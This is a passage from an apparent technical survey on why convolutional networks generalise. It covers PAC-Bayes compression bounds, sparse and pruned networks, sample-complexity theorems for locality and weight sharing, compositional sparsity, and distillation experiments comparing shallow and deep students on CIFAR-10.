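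Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, used a tighter code to get a meaningful bound on error. They compressed networks during training by letting the weights move only within a small random subspace, rounding the coordinates to a few values and coding the result compactly. On CIFAR-10 this guaranteed an error of at most 58.2%, compared with 90% for guessing. When they used part of the training set to choose the starting point, the bound fell to 16.6%, but they point out that most of the learning then happens before the bound applies, so the guarantee is little more than a check on held-out images.

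They also compared a convolutional and a fully connected network with 500,000 weights each. The convolutional network compressed better on CIFAR-10, but worse once they had shuffled the pixels. The number of weights was the same throughout, so the saving comes from a match between local filters and the structure of photographs.

### Networks that learn to be local

If sparse connections are what matters, a training method that favours zeros might find them without being told which pixels are neighbours. Neyshabur's method, β-LASSO, adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights and then sets small weights to zero. With step size $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, each update is

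$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\big(\nabla \hat R(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)\big), \qquad \text{then } \theta_i \leftarrow 0 \text{ if } |\theta_i| < \beta\lambda$$

Neyshabur applied it to the shallow fully connected network for 4,000 epochs. With $\beta = 50$ the network reached 85.19% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.63% under ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 85.86% for the locally connected version. Accuracy was already 82.45% with $\beta = 0$, so much of the gain came from the penalty itself. Neyshabur lists 74.3% for a fully connected network that learned from a deep convolutional teacher.

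The trained network's first layer had fewer non-zero weights than the locally connected version and slightly more than the convolutional one. Its filters read scattered pixels within small neighbourhoods and skipped many adjacent ones, presumably because adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information. Neither the architecture nor the algorithm uses pixel positions, so the method would do equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way.

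Pruning leads to a similar result. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, repeatedly trained a fully connected network on visual tasks and removed its smallest weights. The surviving connections were local and resembled those of a convolutional network. Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, investigated which property of images causes this. They removed 30% of the remaining weights in each of ten rounds, leaving about 3%. After each round they reset the surviving weights to values from early in training. On ImageNet32 the remaining connections were local. On artificial images with the same averages and pairwise pixel correlations, but without the higher-order structure that sharp edges create, the remaining connections were diffuse and had no visible structure. So the benefit of locality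 depends on the images, and correlation between neighbouring pixels isn't enough to produce it.

### How many examples each architecture needs

For particular tasks, some theorems can show that a fully connected network wouldn't catch up even with better training, which experiments on a few datasets can't do. The Gaussian task from the Princeton notes, in which the label records which half of the input has the larger sum of squares, comes from Li, Zhang and Arora (2020). Their paper, *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proves that fully connected networks of any depth and width need at least on the order of $d^2$ examples for $d$ inputs.

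A smaller example of theirs shows why. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. Ordinary gradient training of a fully connected network treats all rotations of the data alike, so its prediction can depend on a new input only through that input's inner products with the training inputs. With fewer than $d/2$ training examples, at least half of new inputs have their non-zero number in a position that no training example covered. For these inputs, all the inner products are zero, so the prediction can't depend on the label and the network is wrong on half of them, which makes its overall error at least 25%.

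The argument applies only to training methods that have no preferred directions. A penalty on absolute weight size singles out the pixel axes, as does the optimiser Adam. The $d^2$ bound therefore doesn't apply to β-LASSO, which may be part of the reason it works. But β-LASSO still treats all orderings of the pixels alike, and Li and colleagues give a separate bound for such methods on the task of telling two adjacent white pixels from two white pixels with a gap between them. To get the error down to one in eight with probability 7/8, these methods need at least $d/10$ examples, or about 307 for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, whereas a two-layer convolutional network that fits its training set needs five.

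Wang and Wu (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, separated the effect of locality from that of weight sharing. The input is $4d$ Gaussian numbers. The target takes the difference of squares within each neighbouring pair, adds these up over each half of the input, and multiplies the two sums. Ignoring smaller factors, a convolutional network needs on the order of $\log^2 d$ examples, a locally connected one $d$, and a fully connected one at least $d^2$. The locally connected network needs more examples than the convolutional one because it must learn separately for each of the $2d$ pairs which member counts as positive, while a shared filter learns this once for all pairs.

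Their analysis also shows how locality creates a need for depth. Computing the product of two distant inputs requires a unit that depends on both. With filters of size 2 and an input of 1,024 numbers, guaranteeing such a unit for any pair takes ten convolutional layers if every layer downsamples, and 1,023 if none do. One fully connected layer would be enough. In this setting, part of what depth does is undo a restriction imposed by locality, but the restriction is still worthwhile because it greatly reduces the number of training examples the network needs.

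Wang and Wu's upper limits for convolutional and locally connected networks assume that training minimises a penalised loss, which it may not do in practice. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, instead analysed a form of gradient descent, on a task closer to image recognition. An image has $k$ patches of $d$ numbers. One random patch contains a fixed pattern or its negative, plus noise, the others contain only noise, and the label is the pattern's sign. If we ignore the noise level and logarithms, about $k+d$ examples are enough for a convolutional network. A locally connected network needs at least on the order of $kd$, because it must learn the pattern separately in every patch, and a fully connected one $k^2d$, because it must also learn where the patches are. Cutting a CIFAR-10 image into 64 patches of 4×4 pixels gives $k=64$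 and $d=48$, so the three expressions come to 112, 3,072 and 196,608.

On these tasks weight sharing saves a factor of about 27 in the 64-patch example, compared with 64 for locality. In Neyshabur's experiment it added only a few points of accuracy, while locality added 7 to 22. Correlation between different parts of a photograph may explain some of the discrepancy. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, studied one-hidden-layer networks that learn from a convolutional network with known weights. When the $P$ positions of the input are independent, the locally connected network follows the same learning curve as the convolutional one but takes $P$ times as long. When positions are correlated, sharing can help less. With learning rates tuned to the length of training, the locally connected network has lower error early on, and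 the convolutional one has lower error later.

Their model doesn't reproduce Neyshabur's ranking, though, because in it, using a filter of the right size instead of a larger one reduces the number of examples needed by only a logarithmic factor. The sizes of the two effects evidently depend heavily on how one models an image.

### Patches and the stability of training

All of these results specify the function to be learned, but Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) make no assumption about it in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*. They rely on the fact that, during gradient descent, the sharpness of the training loss (its largest curvature in any direction) typically rises until it hovers around $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Solutions much sharper than that are unstable, so gradient descent can't stay at them. They study whether the remaining solutions generalise.

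The network has one hidden layer. Unit $k$ applies a filter $w_k$ with a threshold to every patch, averages the results over the patches and passes them on with output weight $v_k$. Liang and colleagues prove that at any solution with sharpness of at most $2/\eta$,

$$\sum_k |v_k|\,\|w_k\|\,g_k \le \frac1\eta - \frac12 + (B+1)\sqrt{2\hat L}$$

where $\hat L$ is the training loss and $B$ the largest length of an input. The factor $g_k$ depends on the training patches. It is large for a unit that is active on many patches, which must therefore have small weights, and close to zero for a unit that is active on very few.

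Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. The stability condition then gives no useful guarantee for a fully connected network, because a unit can single out one input and memorise its label. A small patch with 27 of an input's 3,072 coordinates has a typical length of about 0.09 when the whole input has length 1. Such patches crowd together near the origin, and no flat boundary can cut off one without cutting off many others. Liang and colleagues prove that the gap between training and test risk then shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/6}$. This is slow, since halving the bound takes about 64 times as many examples, and the constants may be large. But the rate hardly depends on the input dimension. They prove a similar result without weight sharing, which agrees with Neyshabur's finding that locality accounts for most of the benefit.

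Sparse connections alone don't guarantee this. Liang and colleagues also construct a counterexample in which every training image with a non-zero label contains a patch of length 1 that appears nowhere else, and no patch is longer. A network with at most one hidden unit per image can then give each such patch a unit of its own and fit any labels at all, including random ones. With $n$ images, $J$ patches per image and labels of size at most $D$, its sharpness is at most

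$$1 + \frac{D^2 + 2/J^2}{n}$$

For a large training set this is barely above 1, while the threshold $2/\eta$ is 10 at a step size of 0.2. Gradient descent could therefore remain at a solution that has memorised pure noise.

Real photographs seem closer to the favourable case. Among 3×3 colour patches from CIFAR-10, 90% of the variance lies along 3 of 27 directions, whereas whole images need more than 100. When Liang and colleagues trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 images with noisy labels, the fully connected network fitted the noise, while the sparse network's training error stopped falling near the noise level.

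### Extra layers in sparse and dense networks

Sparse connections may lower test risk by reducing estimation error, but Neyshabur's experiment compares only depths 3 and 10, and the theorems of Liang and colleagues cover a single hidden layer, so neither tests what happens when a network has far more layers than it needs. Extending the theorems to many layers isn't straightforward, because filters in later layers can have many more inputs. A 3×3 filter in the first layer has 27 inputs, while one in ResNet-50 can take 512 channels, or 4,608 inputs, which is more than the number of values in a whole CIFAR-10 image. Whether those larger patches also cluster depends on what the earlier layers have learned.

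The description-length bound does apply at any depth. Adding layers adds weights, which raises the bound, and training risk cannot fall further once the network interpolates. Taken literally, this implies that test risk is U-shaped in depth. But like the bound based on VC dimension, this one also grows with width, although widening interpolating ResNets lowered their test loss. The much tighter bounds of Lotfi and colleagues have the same problem, since they favour smaller networks although larger ones tend to generalise better.

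Bounds based on the size of the weights treat sparse connections more carefully. Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, proved one for deep networks that doesn't rely on weight sharing. For a network with $L$ layers that interpolates its $n$ training images, the main term has the form

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{L}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\prod_l k_l}$$

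times a factor for the size of the pixels, up to constants and a logarithm. Here $\rho$ is the product of the sizes of the filters, layer by layer, and $k_l$ is the number of positions a filter covers. If patches don't overlap, the product of the $k_l$ is only the number of pixels, and the explicit cost of depth is a mild $\sqrt L$. But a 3×3 filter that moves one pixel at a time multiplies the bound by 3 at every layer, whatever its weights. Layers that merely copy their input inflate this bound too, as they do the one that Parkinson and colleagues use: a layer that copies 64 channels multiplies it by 8 for its weights and by 3 for its patches, or 24 in all. The experiments of Galanti and colleagues used networks of 5 and 6 layers and tracked only $\rho/\sqrt n$, which came out below 1 for the 5-layer network with more than 10,000 images. They give no evidence about large depth.

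The closest thing to a test is Neyshabur's comparison of deep and shallow fully connected networks. The deep network has about as many weights as the shallow one but scores 15 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 16 points lower on CIFAR-100, and training it for ten times as long made it slightly worse on both. Depth seems to hurt where sparse connections are absent. Excess depth could also hurt convolutional networks, because stacking local layers lets units combine increasingly distant pixels. After 16 layers of 3×3 filters, a unit's receptive field is wider than a CIFAR-10 image. Nichani and colleagues found that the accuracy of their simple convolutional stacks fell towards that of a fully connected network as they added layers. If the benefit of sparse connections comes from limiting how freely units combine distant pixels, too many layers might gradually reduce that benefit.

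The evidence for this is thin. A deep stack still shares its weights, and the pixels that strongly affect a unit spread much more slowly than its receptive field. Neyshabur reports only test accuracy for the deep fully connected network, so it could have done poorly because it never fitted the training images well, as happened with He and colleagues' plain networks. On SVHN, the deep network was also ahead of the shallow fully connected one after 400 epochs, with 92.52% against 88.64%, and fell behind only with longer training, although Neyshabur writes that the shallow one did better in all experiments.

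## When does a sparse target function call for depth?

Sparse connections help only when they suit the function the network has to learn, so theorists also describe target functions as sparse. A function of many inputs is compositionally sparse if it can be built from a modest number of simpler functions, each with only a few inputs. According to the theory, a network for such a target is deep enough if it has one layer of units for each stage of the construction.

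### A tree of two-variable functions

The main example in the literature is a function of eight inputs, which Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, write in the form

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_8) = g_7\Big(g_5\big(g_1(x_1,x_2),\,g_2(x_3,x_4)\big),\;g_6\big(g_3(x_5,x_6),\,g_4(x_7,x_8)\big)\Big)$$

This can be drawn as a binary tree with three levels and seven nodes, where each node is a function of two variables. The product of eight numbers has this form, since one can multiply the numbers in pairs, multiply the four results in pairs, and then multiply the last two.

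The general definition in *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) allows any diagram without loops. The number of nodes may grow at most polynomially with the number of inputs $d$, and the number of inputs to each node must stay below a fixed constant.

Here, "compositional" describes the target function, although people often call images compositional because objects have parts. Poggio and colleagues point out that, for the same photographs, one task can have a compositional target function while another does not.

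### Counting the units

How many units does a network need to come within $\epsilon$ of the target at every input? The answer depends on how smooth the target is. Suppose that each node function has $m$ continuous derivatives and that they are all bounded. Poggio and colleagues proved that the number of units is of order

$$\epsilon^{-d/m}\ \text{(one hidden layer)}, \qquad (d-1)\,\epsilon^{-2/m}\ \text{(deep network wired like the tree)}$$

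With $d=8$, $m=2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants, this is $10^{4}=10{,}000$ units for the shallow network and $7\times 10=70$ for the deep one. With 16 inputs, it is 100 million for the shallow network and 150 for the deep one. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions. A similar theorem holds for ReLUs and requires only that the target have a bounded slope. With eight inputs, it gives 100 million units for the shallow network and 700 for the deep one.

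The proof for the deep network applies the shallow result to each node. Each of the $d-1$ nodes has only two inputs, so $\epsilon^{-2/m}$ units are enough for it. The errors of the lower nodes then pass through the upper ones. If no function in a chain of $H$ functions magnifies differences in its input by more than a factor $K$, and the network approximates each function to within $\epsilon$, the total error is at most $HK^{H-1}\epsilon$. For three levels, this bound is $3\epsilon$ when $K=1$ and $12\epsilon$ when $K=2$, so a tall tree of steep functions needs very accurate nodes.

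The constructions behind the theorem give exact network sizes for the product of eight numbers. A shallow network with $\binom{16}{8}=12{,}870$ units can approximate any polynomial of degree 8 in eight variables, including this product, to any accuracy. The tree needs $\binom{4}{2}=6$ units for each of the seven multiplications, or 42 in all.

For trees of other shapes, the number of units is $\sum_v \epsilon^{-d_v/m_v}$, where $d_v$ is the number of inputs to node $v$ and $m_v$ is its smoothness. The node with the largest ratio $d_v/m_v$ dominates the count. If a single node takes all eight inputs and has two derivatives, the count goes back up to 10,000. Depth can also help without reducing the number of inputs. The function $|x^2-y^2|$ has a kink, so a general method for functions of two variables needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ units. Computing the smooth part $t = x^2-y^2$ first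 leaves only $|t|$, a function of one variable, which needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-1}$ units.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to shallow networks, because the count $\epsilon^{-d/m}$ is the best possible for the class of all smooth functions of $d$ variables, most of which are not trees. Poggio and colleagues argue that a shallow network can't exploit the tree structure, and they call it natural to assume that it needs exponentially many units for tree functions too. The lower bound they prove for a class of compositional functions is much weaker. Up to a constant, the worst-case error of a shallow network with $N$ units is at least $2^{-N/(d-1)}$. For $d=8$ and $N=70$ this is about 0.001, so the bound doesn't rule out a shallow network of 70 units reaching an accuracy of 0.1. The firm separations between deep and shallow networks are still those for specially built functions, such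 as Telgarsky's sawtooth.

Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, which lists the language model GPT-5 as a co-author, writes that a network with one hidden layer would need exponentially many units for the product of its inputs. But when every input is 1 or −1, the product is parity, which a small network with one hidden layer can compute. So any such lower bound has to rely on inputs between those values or on the type of unit.

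### Why locality matters more than weight sharing

The proof uses the fact that each node has only two inputs, and it doesn't require any two nodes to be the same. Weight sharing is the special case in which all nodes on a level compute one function, so that $g_1=g_2=g_3=g_4$ and $g_5=g_6$. The network then has three different functions to represent instead of seven, or 10 instead of 1,023 with 1,024 inputs, which is about a hundredfold reduction. Locality, by contrast, changes the exponent of $1/\epsilon$ from $d/m$ to $2/m$, which is from 512 to 1 with 1,024 inputs and $m=2$. *Deep vs. shallow networks* (2016), an earlier paper on the same theory, describes the layout of the most successful convolutional networks as a tree of this kind extended to two dimensions, and also shows that a network with shared weights can approximate such functions well.

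Poggio and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with two 5-layer networks, one with weight sharing and one without. Both had four layers of 3×3 filters at stride 2, followed by a fully connected classifier. After 60 epochs, both did much better than fully connected networks of 2 and 5 layers with 512 units per hidden layer. This agrees with Neyshabur's later, larger comparison, but neither experiment shows that CIFAR-10's labels follow a tree. A local network could also do well because its patches are hard to memorise, as in the theory of Liang and colleagues, which assumes nothing about the target.

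### Almost every useful function qualifies

In 2016 Poggio and colleagues had no firm explanation for why the functions people want to learn should be compositionally sparse. They doubted that the local laws of physics were the reason and conjectured that the wiring of the human cortex leads people to ask questions with this structure. In *Compositional sparsity of learnable functions* (2024), Poggio and Fraser gave a much more general explanation, which is that every function a computer can compute efficiently is compositionally sparse. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps grows at most polynomially with input size. Danhofer and colleagues supplied a proof, and Poggio gave another for functions of real numbers.

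The proof has three steps:

1. Round the inputs and outputs to a fixed number of bits.
2. Write out the program's run as a circuit. Each step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, changes a small piece of memory in a way that depends on only a few symbols. Logic gates with at most three inputs each can therefore carry out the step, and the total number of gates is polynomial.
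3. Replace each gate by a few units. For inputs of 0 and 1, for instance, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ computes "x and y".

The result is a deep, sparse network of polynomial size. Its depth is also polynomial and can far exceed the three levels of the eight-input tree, because some programs have to run their steps in sequence.

Nearly all useful functions are compositionally sparse, and Danhofer and colleagues themselves describe the property as not very restrictive. A computer can evaluate any trained network efficiently, so even a network that has memorised its training images and fails on new ones is compositionally sparse. The property therefore can't distinguish good fits from bad ones. For a convolutional network, it matters whether the target has a tree that is short, smooth and local in the image, and the general theorem guarantees none of these. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*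 (2026) starts from an explicit computation of the target and converts it into a network with stated depth, width and size. This gives a more concrete estimate of the depth, but it requires already knowing how to compute the target.

### Finding the tree from examples

Training may not find a suitable network even when one exists. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali about one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and on which much of cryptography relies. If such functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every polynomial-size circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. All these circuits are compositionally sparse, so sparsity alone wouldn't guarantee that a function can be learned efficiently.

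Some families are learnable, though. In staircase functions, each complicated term extends a simpler one, and layer-by-layer training on specialised networks can learn them in polynomial time. Labels for the intermediate results also help. According to Danhofer and colleagues, one can learn any efficiently computable function given a training set for each node of one of its trees. Image datasets have no such labels, and it is an open question whether stochastic gradient descent finds the nodes without them. Solvable teacher-student models address the separate question of how much data is needed to learn hierarchical targets.

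A target function may not have a unique tree. For example, the product of eight numbers is the same however they are paired. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) notes that input-output examples need not identify the target's graph. The paper therefore uses the graph as a reference for judging a network's structure and does not require the learner to recover it.

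### Bounds on test risk

Galanti and colleagues remark that the approximation theorems have no implications for generalization. Their own bound, described earlier, covers generalization for networks that interpolate. If the filters cover two positions without overlap, as in a binary tree with $L$ layers, and no pixel is much brighter than the average, an older bound for fully connected networks, applied to the same network, is larger than theirs by a factor of $2^{L(L-1)/4}$. That factor is about 3 for eight inputs and about 6 million for 1,024.

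It is harder to tell how the newer bound changes with depth, because it also contains $\rho$, the product of the filter sizes, which changes too. Galanti and colleagues held the size of the filters at 0.1 in every layer but the last of their 5-layer network. Inserting another 3×3 layer at stride 1 with filters of that size would multiply the bound's main term by about $0.1\times 3=0.3$, apart from the slow growth of its factor $\sqrt L$. But it would also weaken the signal, so the last layer would probably need larger weights to fit the labels, which would raise $\rho$ again. The bound could therefore rise or fall, depending on the weights that training finds.

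A newer theory handles approximation and estimation together. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, limit the product of the layers' sizes to a budget $K$ and allow any width above a minimum. A larger budget lowers the approximation error as a power of $K$, and raises the bound on the estimation error in proportion to $K/\sqrt n$. Balancing the two gives a bound on the excess test risk. For a binary tree of height $H$ whose nodes have gradients that change at a bounded rate, their formula works out to

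$$n^{-1/(4H+2)}$$

up to constants. With eight inputs this is $n^{-1/14}$, so halving the bound takes about 16,000 times as many examples. The classical rate for all functions of eight variables with the same smoothness is $n^{-1/3}$, which is faster even though it ignores the tree. By these formulas the new bound overtakes the classical one only from 128 inputs upwards. Its authors do not know whether their rates are the best possible.

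Still, depth and width affect their bound differently, as they do in the experiments on interpolating ResNets. Extra width doesn't worsen the bound, whereas extra depth worsens the approximation exponent. The construction therefore uses wide blocks with few layers, for a total of $6H$ hidden layers, or 18 for eight inputs. The theorem covers only networks of that depth, so it doesn't show what happens to a network with 100 layers. It also concerns a learner that minimises training loss within the budget, and Huang, Rosasco and colleagues leave the connection to interpolating networks as an open question.

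### Layers beyond the height of the tree

With one hidden layer per level, the eight-input tree calls for three hidden layers, and a tree over the 1,024 pixels of a 32×32 greyscale image calls for ten. Extra layers don't harm approximation because the network's graph only has to contain the target's graph, as Poggio and colleagues explain. The theory alone therefore predicts that depth stops helping at the height of the tree and does no harm beyond it.

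Poggio and colleagues do note a drawback of the surplus, which is that training has to set all $r$ weights of the actual network, not just the smaller number $r^*$ in a network that matches the tree exactly. If the bound on estimation error grows with $r$, test risk could fall as depth increases to the height of the tree and rise beyond it. But $r$ also grows with width, so this explanation has the same problem as the bound based on VC dimension. They add that a learning algorithm that favours sparse weights might avoid some of the extra estimation error.

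The height is also hard to determine. A chain of seven multiplications computes the same product as the tree of three levels, and nobody can determine the height of the best tree for CIFAR-10 from the images and labels. We therefore can't use the theory to predict whether 18 layers are too many or 100 too few.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, make a more definite claim about excess depth. They study the share of weight settings fitting the training data that have a sparse, tree-like structure. For a target with $P$ node functions, this share is zero below a depth of $\lceil\log_2(P+1)\rceil$, which is 3 for the eight-input tree. Each layer beyond that depth divides their bound on the share by $W^P$, where $W$ is the width. At 14 units, the smallest width they allow for this tree, one extra layer divides the bound by about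 105 million. If training picked a fit roughly at random, an overly deep network would almost never find the tree.

Their experiments partly support this. They trained small fully connected networks to reproduce a single picture, such as a skull or an apple, by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. They scored each network by the share of its weights that they could disturb while a vision-language model still recognised the picture. The score peaked at a depth that varied by picture and dropped when they added or removed layers.

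These results don't yet explain the rise in test risk. Do and colleagues didn't measure error on new data, and they deliberately left out convolutional networks. Their definition of the share is also doubtful. In a fully connected network, a tree-like structure requires most weights to be exactly zero. Such settings have zero volume, so the share would be zero at every depth. If we read the share more loosely, as a count of possible wirings, the argument predicts that extra width also makes the tree harder to find, which is hard to reconcile with the benefit of width in interpolating ResNets.

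## Can a shallow network learn to imitate a deep convolutional one?

Distillation offers a way to study how much depth CIFAR-10 requires, which nobody can determine by inspecting its images and labels. Researchers train a deep teacher network, then train a shallower student to reproduce the teacher's outputs instead of the original labels. If the student becomes as accurate as the teacher, its architecture can represent an equally accurate function. If the same architecture is less accurate when trained on the original labels, the shortfall must come from estimation or optimisation error, so the teacher's extra layers help with learning the function, not representing it. A failed imitation is less conclusive, because the student may have had the capacity but trained badly.

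The deep network and the shallow one that imitates it both learn from real data. This differs from the solvable teacher-student models that theorists study, in which a known function generates the labels and theorists calculate how much data a student needs.

### Ba and Caruana's test

An older technique, model compression, used small networks to copy large ensembles, which are groups of networks that average their predictions. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, turned it into a test of depth. Their students learn the teacher's logits, the scores $z_k$ that a network computes for each class before it converts them into probabilities $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. For a student $g$ and $T$ training inputs, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

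$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|g(x_t)-z_t\|^2$$

Logits carry more information than probabilities. Logits of 10, 20 and 30 give probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995. A student trained to match these probabilities could practically ignore the first two classes, while one trained to match the logits has to learn that the teacher scores the second class well above the first.

Imitation worked best on TIMIT, a set of speech recordings used for phoneme recognition. The students were fully connected networks with one hidden layer. A student with 8,000 hidden units and about 12 million weights had an error of 23.1% when trained on the labels and 21.6% when trained to imitate an ensemble of nine deep convolutional networks. The imitating student did slightly better than a network with three hidden layers and a similar number of weights, which had an error of 21.9%. With 400,000 hidden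 units, the student's error was 23.6% with the labels and 20.0% with the ensemble, close to the 19.5% of a single deep convolutional network.

Imitation was harder on photographs. On CIFAR-10, Ba and Caruana found that networks without convolution did badly at any depth, so they gave their student one convolutional layer with pooling, followed by a large fully connected layer, for about 70 million weights in total. They also added a million similar unlabelled photographs for the teacher to score. The student's error was 21.8% when trained on labels and 14.2% when trained to imitate an ensemble of four convolutional networks, compared with 11.0% for the ensemble.

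Ba and Caruana saw little evidence that shallow networks lack capacity, because their students kept improving as the teachers got better, and they blamed the training and regularisation methods. This is a fair reading of the speech results, but the CIFAR-10 result supports it less well, since the student was about 30 times the size of a single teacher network and still less accurate.

### Students of equal size

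Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a stronger teacher and smaller students. They answered yes to the question in their title, *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to Be Deep and Convolutional?*

They trained 129 networks, each with eight convolutional layers and two fully connected hidden layers, using an automatic search over 18 settings such as the learning rate, dropout rates and layer widths. The best network classified 92.78% of the test images correctly. A teacher made by averaging the logits of 16 of the networks classified 93.8% correctly.

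The students had 1, 3.16, 10 or 31.6 million weights. Some were fully connected, with one to five hidden layers. The others had one to four convolutional layers followed by one fully connected hidden layer. All learned to match the teacher's logits on the same randomly cropped, mirrored and recoloured versions of 40,000 training photographs. Urban and colleagues tuned the students by automatic search too, because a failure would mean little if they were poorly trained. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the convolutional students and for networks of the same design trained on the labels instead.

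| Convolutional layers | Labels, 10 million weights | Teacher, 1 million | Teacher, 10 million | Teacher, 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6 | 84.5 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| 2 | 88.9 | 87.9 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| 3 | 91.2 | 90.7 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| 4 | 91.8 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

Adding layers improved the students' accuracy more than adding weights did. Giving the student with one convolutional layer about 30 times as many weights raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 87.7%, while a student with two convolutional layers reached 87.9% with one million weights. The smallest student with four convolutional layers was more accurate than the largest with two.

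At 10 million weights, training with a teacher raised accuracy by 2.7 points for networks with one convolutional layer and by 0.8 points for networks with four. Shallow networks therefore gain the most from a teacher, as we would expect if training on labels alone is part of why they do worse. But the gap between one layer and four only shrank from about 7 points to about 5.

The fully connected students did far worse. With 31.6 million weights, their accuracy was 70.2% with one hidden layer, 74.3% with two, 73.9% with three, 72.0% with four and 71.5% with five. Urban and colleagues thought it very unlikely that a shallow network without convolution and with 100 million weights or fewer could match a convolutional one.

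Some later work on distillation is about size rather than depth. In *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs* (2026), a student 21.6 times smaller than its teacher scored only 2.76 points lower on CIFAR-100. A smaller student isn't necessarily shallower, so this result doesn't contradict Urban and colleagues.

The answer can also depend on the task. In *Real-Time Distributed Optical Fiber Vibration Recognition via Extreme Lightweight Model* (2025), students with one to five convolutional layers learned to classify vibration signals from optical fibres. The one-layer student reached 95.72%, slightly more than the deeper students and very close to the best ResNet-34. As with speech, the data are signals over time, and a single convolutional layer seems to be enough.

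### What a failed imitation shows

Shallow students could fail on photographs either because they can't represent the teacher's function or because training doesn't find it. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained a student to imitate a 56-layer ResNet that had learned CIFAR-100. The student had the same architecture, so with the teacher's weights it would have reproduced the teacher's outputs exactly. After training, though, it often disagreed with the teacher about the class of a test image.

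Stanton and colleagues tested several explanations for why students disagree with their teachers. Increasing the student's capacity made very little difference when the teacher was an ensemble, and networks without residual connections showed the same disagreement. Adding images generated by another network raised agreement only modestly. They concluded that optimisation is a key reason, because the student did not match the teacher's outputs even on its training images.

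This weakens the inference that a student could not match its teacher because it did not, but it doesn't explain the accuracy gap that Urban and colleagues found. The 56-layer student was often more accurate than its teacher, and its test accuracy fell as it learned to agree with the teacher more closely. The one-layer convolutional students, however, were about 5 to 8 points less accurate than the best single network in their teacher. Shallow students either suffer much more from poor optimisation or lack capacity at these sizes.

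Newer evidence shows how much the training method can matter. In *Network of Theseus (like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) start with a guide network and replace its parts one by one with parts of a different architecture. They train each new part to represent images as the original part did. Once they have replaced every part, they train the new network on the labels in the ordinary way.

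To compare two layers, they show both the same batch of images and make a table of how similar each pair of images looks within each layer. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables, after subtracting averages, the agreement between them is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{tr}(LL)}}$$

This measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when the tables are proportional to each other. It works for layers of different sizes and types because the size of each table depends only on the number of images.

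The most relevant experiment turns a 50-layer ResNet into an 18-layer one on ImageNet. The 50-layer network, which served as the guide, had an accuracy of 76.13%. An 18-layer ResNet trained directly on the labels for the same number of steps reached 68.90%, while the one that replaced the guide reached 73.81%. The 18-layer architecture could therefore represent a function about 5 points more accurate than the one ordinary training found, which closes roughly two thirds of the gap between the two depths. Even a guide with random weights raised the 18-layer network's accuracy to 71.61%.

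Urban and colleagues left open why a network needs extra layers to learn accurately from ordinary labels. This experiment supports Ba and Caruana's suggestion that depth makes learning easier, at least between 18 and 50 layers, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of networks with one or two convolutional layers.

Subramaniam and colleagues also converted the 18-layer ResNet into a fully connected network and varied the order in which the new layers trained. Every version had the same architecture and number of training steps. Accuracy was 62.12% when each new layer trained together with the layers already replaced, 57.98% when all layers trained at once, 45.10% when each trained separately, and 30.73% when each trained with the earlier replacements frozen. It was 40.01% without any matching. Because accuracy varied by more than 30 points between networks of identical capacity, it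 is risky to infer a limit on capacity from one training method, even a carefully tuned one.

### Accurate networks without convolution

Later work has weakened Urban and colleagues' conclusion about fully connected networks more than their conclusion about depth. Their best fully connected student reached 74.3% accuracy. Neyshabur reached 85.19% without a teacher by using a penalty that makes most weights zero, though in a much larger network.

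More training data also helps. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained fully connected networks with residual connections. Their best network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with heavily altered training images and 5,000 epochs, reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for an 18-layer ResNet. They then trained similar networks on ImageNet-21k, which has about 12 million photographs in 11,000 classes, and adapted them to CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose to 94.2%, and to 95.5% when they averaged predictions over several altered copies of each test image.

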